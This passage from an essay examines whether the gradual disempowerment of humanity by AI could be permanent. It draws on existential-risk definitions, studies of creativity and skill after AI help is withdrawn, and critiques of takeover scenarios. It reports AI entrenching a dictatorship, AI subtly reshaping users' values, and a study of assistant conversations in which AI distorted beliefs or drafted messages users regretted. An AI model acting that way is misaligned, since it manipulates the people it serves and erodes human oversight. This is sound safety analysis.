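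A permanent core can therefore leave a great deal open to revision. The eternity clause is also less permanent than its name suggests. The Basic Law provides for its own replacement if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the clause would bind them in doing so. The clause also doesn't expressly protect itself, so in theory parliament could delete it and then amend whatever it had protected, though most German legal scholars think this would be invalid. At most, the clause prevents a parliament that obeys the constitution from reversing certain changes.

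In Honduras, such a clause lasted only as long as the judges supported it. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and forbade amending that limit. In 2015 the Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and two years later the sitting president won a second term.

Judges can also use an unamendable clause to block cultural change. In 2008 a large majority of the Turkish parliament amended the constitution to let women wear headscarves at universities. The Constitutional Court annulled the amendment because it conflicted with secularism, which the constitution places beyond amendment. Within a few years, most universities had stopped enforcing the headscarf ban. The ruling had only delayed the change, but in the meantime a few judges had decided for everyone what secularism required.

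A clause meant to keep a culture revisable should probably be narrow. "Parliament must hold an election at least every five years" leaves judges much less to interpret than "the state is secular". But a narrow clause is easier to evade, since a government can hold elections on time and still control what voters hear.

### Why permanence makes a catastrophe existential

The same concern for keeping options open is part of why some philosophers treat permanent losses as a separate class of disaster. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth too early or permanently ruin most of its "potential for desirable future development". The event itself is an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He explains that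 losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Both use "humanity" broadly, so it needn't be a catastrophe if very different descendants replace our species.

Part of the reason is how many people could live in the future. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people see it the other way around. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people were alive at any one time and each lived for about a century, that would allow 10¹⁶ lives. People who recover from a disaster lose a small part of this future, while a permanent disaster may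 destroy nearly all of it.

Bostrom also gives a reason that doesn't depend on counting lives. Since people may be confused about what is valuable, they have strong reason to protect, and if possible strengthen, humanity's ability "to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He describes this as a kind of option value. He wants later generations to have better judgement, more ability to coordinate, greater means and uncorrupted values. This is close to revision capacity for a whole civilisation. Preserving it would keep someone able to learn and choose, which the storytelling calculation assumed.

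He illustrates the danger with a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a badly flawed future that looked better than all the others. In his view, a culture that everyone wanted could therefore be an existential catastrophe if nobody could later revise it.

Neither definition seems to require that recovery be strictly impossible. Bostrom calls a future irremediably flawed if people "cannot feasibly" put it right. Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why a stricter reading would fail. If humanity's potential meant the best future still possible, hardly anything could destroy it, because some wildly improbable accident could always restore what people had lost. She imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future remains possible, but the takeover still seems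 to be an existential catastrophe.

Greaves suggests defining the catastrophe by how much of the future's expected value it removes. If a free future is worth 100 and one under the dictatorship is worth nothing, a takeover that leaves a 1% chance of a free future reduces the expected value from 100 to 1. If people later overthrew the dictators, their escape could count as a "eucatastrophe", a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event that raises expected value about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it. Greaves deliberately leaves the threshold vague because she thinks a loss of either 90% or 50% could reasonably count as a catastrophe.

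People can also suffer such a catastrophe without knowing it. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows this. The resistance keeps hoping for generations, which is reasonable given what it knows. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened when the regime took over and that discovering the truth would only reveal it.

### A loss that ends

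On this view, a long but temporary loss matters very little compared with a permanent one. Bostrom writes that even a delay of several million years before humanity makes good use of its resources would be "brief". Suppose people lost all influence over their culture for 10,000 years and then recovered completely. If the future lasts a billion years and each good year counts equally, they would lose 0.001% of its value, even if the lost years were worth nothing. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the whole future would be just as bad.

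About 400 generations would live and die during those 10,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist would find the calculation almost irrelevant, because a loss lasting a hundred years is as bad for those people as a permanent one. Delay matters enormously in Bostrom's 2026 paper when he counts only existing people. So how bad a temporary loss is depends on whose lives count as well as how long it lasts.

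A brief loss can also destroy as much value as extinction. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment, before everything returns to normal. A definition based on expected value alone would count this as an existential catastrophe, while Bostrom's and Ord's would not, because they require the loss to be permanent. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and thinks excluding it may be useful, so that the term keeps attention on the dangers people actually face.

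In practice, nobody can know in advance that a long loss will end. If people who had lost influence over their culture had a 1% chance of never regaining it, that chance alone would, on this view, be as bad as 10 million lost years, or a thousand times as bad as the 10,000-year loss itself.

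## What happens when AI is taken away

No society has yet lost its influence over culture to AI and tried to get it back, so the evidence on recovery comes from much smaller cases, in which people had AI help for a few minutes, a week or some months and then worked without it. Some studies measure a cultural state, such as how similar people's ideas are, while others measure a capacity, such as how well people can write or diagnose by themselves.

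### A week with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 university students two creative tasks a day for a week. In one, they had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. In the other, they proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked unaided on day one. From day two to day six, 31 students used ChatGPT while the other 30 continued unaided. On day seven nobody had ChatGPT, and a month later the students listed uses for a sponge, again without it. In all, they produced 3,302 ideas and 427 product proposals.

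ChatGPT helped the students a great deal while they had it. On the sixth day, its users' lists scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 for the other group. The next day, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a gap just short of statistical significance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creative performance fell back to its baseline. The students who had used ChatGPT showed no measurable loss of skill, since they did no worse than those who hadn't. They may even have done slightly better. Their product proposals on the seventh day were more useful, and one of the paper's tables shows them with a significant lead in novelty after a month, although the text reports none.

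The experiment also included a small test of judgement. Students picked the idea they thought was most creative from their own list, and the researchers compared its rating with that of the list's best-rated idea. On the seventh day, the two groups chose about equally well.

The more troubling result concerned similarity. Liu and colleagues used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with related meanings got similar numbers. They then compared pairs of answers, *A* and *B*:

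*similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)*

A score of 1 means the model rates two answers as having the same meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The average scores for the list of uses were as follows.

| Day | ChatGPT available to its group? | Unaided group | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 | -0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
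| 4 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The gap averaged about 0.13 while the students used ChatGPT, so less than half of it remained after a month. It was larger after a month than on the seventh day, although a fading influence should have left a smaller one. Differences between the objects may explain this. Even in the unaided group, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the object, and the students did the last test with only one, the sponge. The effective sample is also smaller than 3,302 ideas, because one student with unusual answers affects every pair that includes her.

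Similarity between people's ideas is a cultural state. Nobody asked these students to differ from one another, and they may have been able to. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". A test after one month can't show that any effect is permanent. Yet according to birolbaskan, in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, the study went viral because someone attached to it the stronger claim that recent users of ChatGPT might have suffered permanent harm.

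### Attempts to repeat the result

The paper by Liu and colleagues still seems to be a preprint, but a larger experiment partly supports it. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), 460 people listed unusual uses for objects. For the first three objects, some people saw seven ideas from the AI model GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

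People who had seen the strategies were now less original than those who had never had help, and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not clearly differ from the unaided group. One might expect nearly the reverse, since a strategy leaves people to do the thinking. In a second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". When people who had received AI hints without the answers later worked alone, their success rate was about 11 percentage points lower than that of people who had received nothing.

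Perhaps people who have just learned one method keep using it when their own would work better. If so, the effect could wear off quickly, and a test one minute later wouldn't show it wearing off. The effect would still matter if millions of people learned the same method from the same system, but they might need only a reason to try another one.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found that work people produce with AI is slightly more alike than work they produce without it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the difference at about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of AI-assisted work would be more like other people's than the average unaided work. A few of the studies also tested people on new tasks afterwards,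 and some of the similarity carried over. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence for this carryover preliminary in an interview for *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). They also stress that their findings don't show that AI reduces creativity.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which permission to use AI on student essays raised the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated by 22 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. The essays got better marks but didn't become more alike. When the students wrote again without AI, the difference in AI-like text had fallen to less than one point. This result too describes a set of texts, and it suggests that whether AI leaves a lasting mark depends on the task and on how people use the help.

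### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT throughout the country at the end of March 2023 because of privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Economists used the block to measure what programmers did without ChatGPT, with data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Releases are rare, and the chance that a developer published one on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and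 their overall activity didn't measurably decline.

A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed over 36,000 users for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant change in overall output. But less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to answers they couldn't recognise as faulty, though they admit that ChatGPT might just have been a distraction.

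In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks and reached a different result. Productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems, rose by 9.6%. ChatGPT improved productivity most for less experienced programmers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

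Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the length of time measured, since programmers design, test and revise over weeks and a window of a few days may miss most of this work. Beginners may at first have done work they already understood and later reached problems they couldn't solve alone, but neither study tested this directly. The loss of about 6% over four weeks seems a better guide to the effect of withdrawal than the loss of 50% over two days, mainly because the four-week figure covers more kinds of work.

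These studies measure how well people can keep working when one tool disappears, not how skilled they are without AI. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, still worked in Italy, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. ChatGPT had also existed for only four months, so hardly anyone could have forgotten how to program without it. The figures for knowledge sharing are closer to a measure of culture, and they are evidence against a simple version of the worry about AI, that people who can ask a machine stop teaching one another.

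Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after it took effect, and so did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. These data don't measure how many people got back to ChatGPT, but they show that demand for a service can continue after a government switches it off. If the storytelling country shut down its AI systems against the wishes of most parents, many would probably look for foreign ones. A shutdown that the parents had chosen might go quite differently, but we can't predict how from Italy's experience.

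### Skills after months of AI help

The most striking evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures.

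This directly measures a capacity that matters to patients, but the study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could account for some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a Norwegian trial, also says that evidence on changes in skill over time is scarce. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that the study covered a single specialty and that the Polish centres' system wasn't generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

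The Polish doctors were also still using AI in other colonoscopies during the same three months, so the study shows what regular use may do to unaided work, but not what would happen if the centres removed the system. If the doctors returned to 28% after two weeks of working unaided, they had probably just become less attentive. If they needed a year of supervised practice, the loss would be much more serious and might involve the hysteresis that Battu's model predicts. A trial could settle this by having doctors work without AI for several months, giving some of them feedback on what they missed, and recording how quickly each group recovered. None of the studies described here included retraining.

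Research on other skills is less alarming. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had just used an AI assistant did no worse on a follow-up exercise without it, and those with less education kept some of their gains. However, the follow-up came immediately and didn't require them to do a new task with the same skills. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming courses. Students who learned with AI did slightly better in exams, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average may describe few courses.

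People's opinions of their own skill are weaker evidence, because a person can feel less able without being less able. *When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026) found that using AI lowered 82 participants' motivation and their ratings of their own creative skills. Feeling less able could still affect what a society does, because a father who believes he can't make up a story may never try, even if he could do it.

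Nearly all the people in these studies learned to write, program or examine patients before they had AI, so they had earlier skills to fall back on. AI had also hardly influenced their colleagues, teachers and books. The young parents in the storytelling country never had the skill. The closest comparison to them would be a doctor who trained with AI from the first day and has no earlier detection rate to return to.

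### Changing the help instead of removing it

A society that dislikes what AI does to its culture might not have to give AI up. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an AI model revise each of 1,375 student essays in three ways. First, they asked it simply to improve the essay. Second, they gave it specific instructions to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments with rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs more logically. Third, they told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, for a total of 6,875 including the originals.

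A second model rated every essay from 1 to 5 on several features. Inoshita and colleagues then measured convergence by how much of the original variance, the spread in the ratings, had disappeared:

*convergence = 1 − (variance after revision / variance before)*

A positive result means the essays became more alike on that feature, and a negative result means they became more varied. For depth of argument, convergence was 0.47 with the vague instruction and 0.52 with the free rewrite, but -0.89 with the specific instruction. The table gives the standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.

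| Feature | Students' originals | Vague instruction | Specific instruction | Free rewrite | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of argument | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Logical connection | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Original structure | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Range of viewpoints | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

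The specific instruction reversed the effect only for depth. Logical connection converged under every instruction, losing between 68% and 78% of its variance, and original structure also converged. Some of this convergence is welcome. With the vague instruction, the average score for logical connection among the weakest third of essays on that measure rose from 2.09 to 4.07, and few teachers would want to undo that improvement for the sake of variety.

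Inoshita and colleagues conclude that convergence depends on how people use AI and isn't inherent to it. But much of the new variety may have come from the model rather than the students. After the specific instruction, the essays had an average depth of 3.36 and a standard deviation of 0.37, almost the same as the 3.37 and 0.35 for essays AI wrote alone. That instruction also moved the essays further from the originals on all five features than either of the other instructions did. It would help to know whether the students who argued most deeply before the revision still did so afterward. Depth ratings could also vary widely even if every essay made the same argument, some more thoroughly than others.

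No student took part in the revisions, so the study measures the state of a collection of texts and provides little evidence about anyone's capacity. A real student could reject half of the model's suggestions, or accept them all and stop thinking. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) did involve people, and gave some of them an incentive to be original. In one of its two studies, the incentive seemed to affect people writing with AI more than people writing alone, though only on some measures. The AI suggestions still made the finished texts more alike than unaided ones.

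Both results suggest that people could undo some convergence by changing what they ask for or reward. In the storytelling country, this would add to parents' revision capacity only if they could make the change without relying on the company.

### What a study of revision capacity would measure

How alike people's work is now doesn't show how well they could change it. Suppose two school classes have spent a year with AI storytellers, and the pupils then write stories of their own. The average similarity between stories is 0.39 in the first class and 0.33 in the second. The teacher then asks each class to make its next stories as different from one another as it can. Similarity falls to 0.25 in the first class but only to 0.32 in the second. A researcher who measured only the first round would have worried more about the first class because its culture was more uniform, even though that class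 was better able to change it.

Even this exercise tests only part of revision capacity, because the teacher decided what should change. A better study would let each class discuss what it disliked about its stories, agree on an aim and write it down before starting. Readers who didn't know the aim could describe how the new stories differed from the old ones, and the researchers could check whether those descriptions matched the aim. The researchers could also test the pupils' judgement by checking whether their opinions of the aim simply followed what the AI system said about it. They would have to return months later to see whether the new stories had spread to the playground or the class had drifted back to the old kind.

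*The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether habitual AI use weakens people's ability to generate ideas and their confidence in that ability. These measures would be useful here, but they wouldn't show whether a group can reach agreement, since every pupil in a class could score well even if the class never agreed on anything.

Some classes would need to go without AI for comparison, and others should perhaps watch television for the same number of hours, in case any steady supply of ready-made stories has the same effect. One of the most useful results would be how many hours of practice pupils need to learn a skill they lack, since this would show how much practice recovery takes and whether that amount rises with each year of AI use.

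Such a study would have to be large, because pupils in one class influence one another. In a standard calculation, *m* is the number of pupils in a class and *r* is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes:

*effective sample = number of pupils / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

With 40 classes of 25 pupils and an *r* of 0.2, the thousand pupils provide about as much information as 172 studied separately. To compare whole towns, each with its own schools, libraries and local newspapers, the researchers would need many towns.

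The length of the studies is a harder problem than their size. The longest follow-up in the creativity experiments was a month, and the students in it used GPT-4, which is far behind the systems people have in late 2026. A study that followed children until they had children of their own would take about 25 years, and the AI storytellers it began with would be obsolete long before it ended. It would also need a comparison group of children raised without AI stories, who may soon be hard to find.

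## Which kind of irreversibility the gradual disempowerment argument needs

No study has followed people long enough to show whether a society could recover from decades of AI-made culture, so anyone who says it couldn't has to argue for that claim. Whether the case for gradual disempowerment succeeds depends on what "irreversible" means in it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from six claims. The last is that if the economy, culture and the state all drift away from human interests, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe. None of the six claims is about how long this loss would last. Permanence appears elsewhere in the paper, partly as a reason to think that disempowerment could end in extinction. Extinction would make the loss permanent, but using it to establish permanence would be circular if permanence is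 already the reason to expect extinction, so the argument needs a separate premise for permanence.

### If nobody can restore the old culture

Suppose "irreversible" means that nobody can restore the earlier culture. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Culture has stayed roughly in line with human interests because people had to make it, choose it and pass it on.
2. AI systems will take over most of this work.
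3. Once they have, nobody will be able to restore the earlier culture.
4. If nobody can restore the earlier culture, people have permanently lost their influence over culture.
5. For similar reasons, people will permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state.
6. A permanent loss of influence over all three is an existential catastrophe.
7. Therefore, AI will bring about an existential catastrophe.

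Premise 3 is plausible, since few cultures of a century ago could return in any strict sense. But premise 4 is false. French-speaking Quebecers probably couldn't bring back the Catholic society of 1950, yet they seem to have more say over their culture than their grandparents had. Children in the storytelling country could grow up without knowing any of the old plots and still invent, criticise and replace stories of their own.

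A defender could restrict premise 4 to cases in which people didn't choose to give up the old culture. But then we would have to find out whether people had any influence over the change, and once we knew that, it would hardly matter whether they could reverse it. A defender could instead call the loss of the old culture a catastrophe in itself, which might appeal to someone who shares G. A. Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things. But the old culture would be just as lost if people had voted to end it, so we can't infer from its loss that they were disempowered.

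This version can also be falsely reassuring. If a company's archive could reproduce the old culture on demand, premise 3 would be false and the argument would fail, even if citizens could change nothing else about what they heard.

### If people lose their revision capacity for good

Now suppose "irreversible" means that people permanently lose their revision capacity:

1. Culture has stayed roughly in line with human interests because people had to make it, choose it and pass it on.
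2. AI systems will take over most of this work.
3. Once they have, people will lose their revision capacity.
4. People who have lost their revision capacity will not regain it.
5. If people permanently lack revision capacity while AI systems do most of the work of culture, they have permanently lost their influence over it.
6. For similar reasons, people will permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state.
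7. A permanent loss of influence over all three is an existential catastrophe.
8. Therefore, AI will bring about an existential catastrophe.

This conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 5 mentions the work of AI systems because people can influence a culture even when they can't revise it. Families do this just by retelling the story they like best, and they lose most of that influence too if AI systems do the retelling.

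For premise 3 to be true, AI must displace people's judgement and their means of acting on it, not only their skills. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She has lost a skill, but she can still understand her situation and act on her values as well as before. Parents who can't make up stories have likewise kept most of what matters if they can tell good stories from bad and can dismiss the company that supplies them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an extreme case of this displacement, in which humanity becomes less able both to set goals and to achieve them.

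The six claims don't establish that people's loss of influence would be permanent, so the argument needs premise 4. Without it, the argument shows only that people would lose their influence for some unknown length of time. Premise 4 can be true even if recovery is possible in any given year, because people may still never recover if the yearly chance of recovery shrinks fast enough.

### Skills and institutions that decay

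One reason to expect permanence is that people forget what they don't practise, and institutions lose staff whose work nobody asks for. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies this to governments. AI systems that compete for attention draw it to vivid emergencies, so governments spend on those and neglect prevention. Experts in slow-moving risks leave or move to crisis teams. Officials then understand less and hand more decisions to AI, which weakens their judgement further. Eventually a government passes what Sahoo calls a reversibility threshold, after which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than using AI that no institution would choose to do it.

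With Sahoo's baseline figures, the model for human decision-making capacity is:

*next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)*

If people delegate every decision, their unused capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo finds that it passes the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With slower decay, this takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster decay, 8 to 12.

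However, nothing in the equation can make capacity grow. If people stopped delegating altogether and practised every day, their capacity would stay where it was, so even a 1% loss would be permanent. The model therefore assumes the permanence it seems to demonstrate. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and decisions reserved for human deliberation, but this equation can't produce a recovery on its own.

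Suppose instead that training restores 5% of the missing capacity each year. Under full delegation and disuse, capacity then settles at about 23% of its original level instead of dwindling to nothing. If people then stopped delegating and began to use their remaining capacity, it would return to 90% of the original level in about 40 years. Regrowth might be much slower when hardly anyone is left to teach, as in Battu's model, where a society that waits too long never recovers. Whether this happens depends on how people relearn, which we can't determine from figures on how fast they forget.

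Sahoo's historical evidence has a similar weakness. By the paper's classification, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never returned to its old level even though the economy had recovered by 2013. This shows that Congress didn't restore the money, but the model is about capacities that become too expensive to restore. Sahoo could fairly reply that it doesn't matter why a government fails to rebuild if it never does, since the permanence premise is about what people will do. But Sahoo expects them not to rebuild because of competition from AI, which had little to do with federal budgets for most of those years.

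### Nothing left to repair the rest

If people lost influence only over culture, they might use the state or the economy to get it back. A parliament could fund human storytellers, for example, or customers could boycott companies that use AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues therefore emphasize the possibility that people lose influence over all three at about the same time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they can correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence public attitudes and government policy. Even a successful repair can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. States that live on oil revenue already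 tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A ministry that protected children from bad AI stories would have to decide which stories were bad, and parents would need some way to control the ministry.

A rough calculation shows why it matters whether failures coincide. Suppose each of the three systems has a 10% chance per decade of slipping out of human control, and that people can repair it within the decade as long as one of the others still works. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same decade is 0.1³, or 0.1%, which comes to about 1% over a century. If the three always fail together, the chance is 10% per decade and about 65% over a century.

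The three systems could fail together in one country and not in another. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that AI will spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union has strict AI laws, China has its own binding rules, and the United States has relied much more on voluntary measures. A country that kept its human storytellers could later teach its neighbours. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that failed for unrelated reasons.

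Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that such differences may not last. If some countries give up economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. A cautious country would then have to survive alongside richer and better-armed rivals. This worry is serious, but it supports the claim that disempowerment would be permanent only if competition eventually overwhelms every cautious country. If one large country held out, that could be enough for people elsewhere to regain influence.

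### A loss that conceals itself

The most distinctive argument for permanence applies only to culture. People notice when they lose their jobs, and they usually notice when their votes stop counting. But culture helps determine what people want, so when AI changes a culture, Sahoo argues in *Memetic Capture*, the change may feel like a change in their own tastes. Boycotts, protests and elections all depend on somebody feeling that something is wrong. If nobody does, people could fail to use these means of recovery even while all of them remain available.

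*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a useful way of stating this. It models a person who relies on an AI adviser and distinguishes two ways in which she might lose out. She may keep her goals but lose the power to achieve them, or she may keep her power while the relationship changes her goals. The mathematics covers only the loss of power and leaves changed goals for later work. But the paper measures disempowerment by the goals she had at the start:

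*disempowerment = what she could have achieved alone − what she can now expect, both valued by her original goals*

Suppose a mother values a world of human storytelling at 10 and a world of AI stories at 4. If a company takes human stories away from her, she loses 6 points and complains. But suppose years of AI stories persuade her that they are worth 10, and she chooses them freely. She is then content, even though she has still lost 6 points by her original standard.

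The figures would be the same for a mother who had tried both kinds of story and changed her mind for good reasons, so we can't use a measure tied to her original goals to tell whether she was captured or learned something.

*Memetic Capture* also makes the argument look stronger than it is by defining memetic capture partly by people's inability to recognise what has happened. A definition can't show that any real change would go unrecognised. For a whole society to miss the loss, AI would have to alter nearly everyone's standards in a similar way, including those of grandparents who remember the old practice and immigrants who grew up with another. That may be possible over several generations, but it's much less likely over ten years.

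In his own remedy, Sahoo assumes that people can detect the loss without relying on how they feel about it. He proposes an index of human influence over culture, based partly on who makes what people watch and hear, who selects it, and how much time people spend with one another rather than with AI. In the storytelling country, where AI systems produce nine out of ten stories, the part that measures who makes culture would be 0.1 whether or not anyone minded. But people would still have to care about the number, because citizens' assemblies would decide how much each part of the index counts, and an assembly whose members had grown up on AI stories might decide that authorship hardly matters. Sahoo therefore wants the assemblies to rule on new kinds of AI before companies release them.

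Self-concealment is the best argument for permanence because it explains why people might not try to recover even when trying would be easy, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

### Whether people notice

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original disempowerment argument, provide some of the little evidence available. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

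In about 50 cases, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting someone. Most of them kept believing it. In about 50 others, users had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative, and frequently regretted it immediately. Some said the message wasn't really them.

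One explanation is that people who sent a message soon saw the consequences and could still judge them by their own standards, whereas someone who believes a conspiracy theory can interpret almost anything as confirmation. If so, people will notice cultural losses soonest when those losses have visible results. For example, a parent would soon see that a new kind of story gave her daughter nightmares, but might never notice that her own idea of a good childhood had changed.

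The study found no confirmed case of distorted values, the main concern of the self-concealment argument. But it could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, so finding none is very weak evidence that none occurred. The study also measured what happened to users rather than what they were capable of, and users who regretted a message could evidently still judge it to some extent. More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A company that trained its systems on such ratings could make the problem worse while its customers became more satisfied.

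Public opposition to AI is better evidence that people can still object. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. He also cites research on reactance, people's tendency to try to win back a freedom they feel is being taken away. On this view, the more AI systems seem to run people's lives, the more resistance they will provoke.

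But people can object without having much effect. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. Today's objectors also grew up before AI could write a decent story. Their objections show that people have revision capacity now, but not that their grandchildren will have it. Jedlička himself describes an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Children who grow up attached to AI companions may defend them against anyone who tries to take them away.

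### A critique of gradual scenarios

Jedlička mainly objects to gradual scenarios as such. He argues that they include feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out feedback that limits it, and that they treat technology as the driving force and the public as passive. In his view, major technologies have repeatedly provoked movements, laws and wars that changed how people used those technologies. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI may itself cause an upheaval, a "social singularity", that could redirect or stop AI development before anyone builds the systems people fear.

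This criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment is the likely result of present trends. If people can respond in many ways, and different countries respond differently, a smooth slide towards the same outcome everywhere seems improbable. The criticism weakens the permanence premise less, because that premise is about what happens after people have lost their revision capacity, when resistance is less likely to help. Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt and expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down.

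More turning points don't always make a future more reversible, either. Jedlička writes that a government that suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order and fix a society's path for decades or permanently. He allows that some paths may end in something like gradual disempowerment, and that people could permanently lose control of AI. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the danger only by the societies that survived. His critique gives us reason to assign the whole argument a lower probability, but he doesn't estimate how much lower, and he says he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a systematic way of building scenarios.

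### Cultures that fail and get replaced

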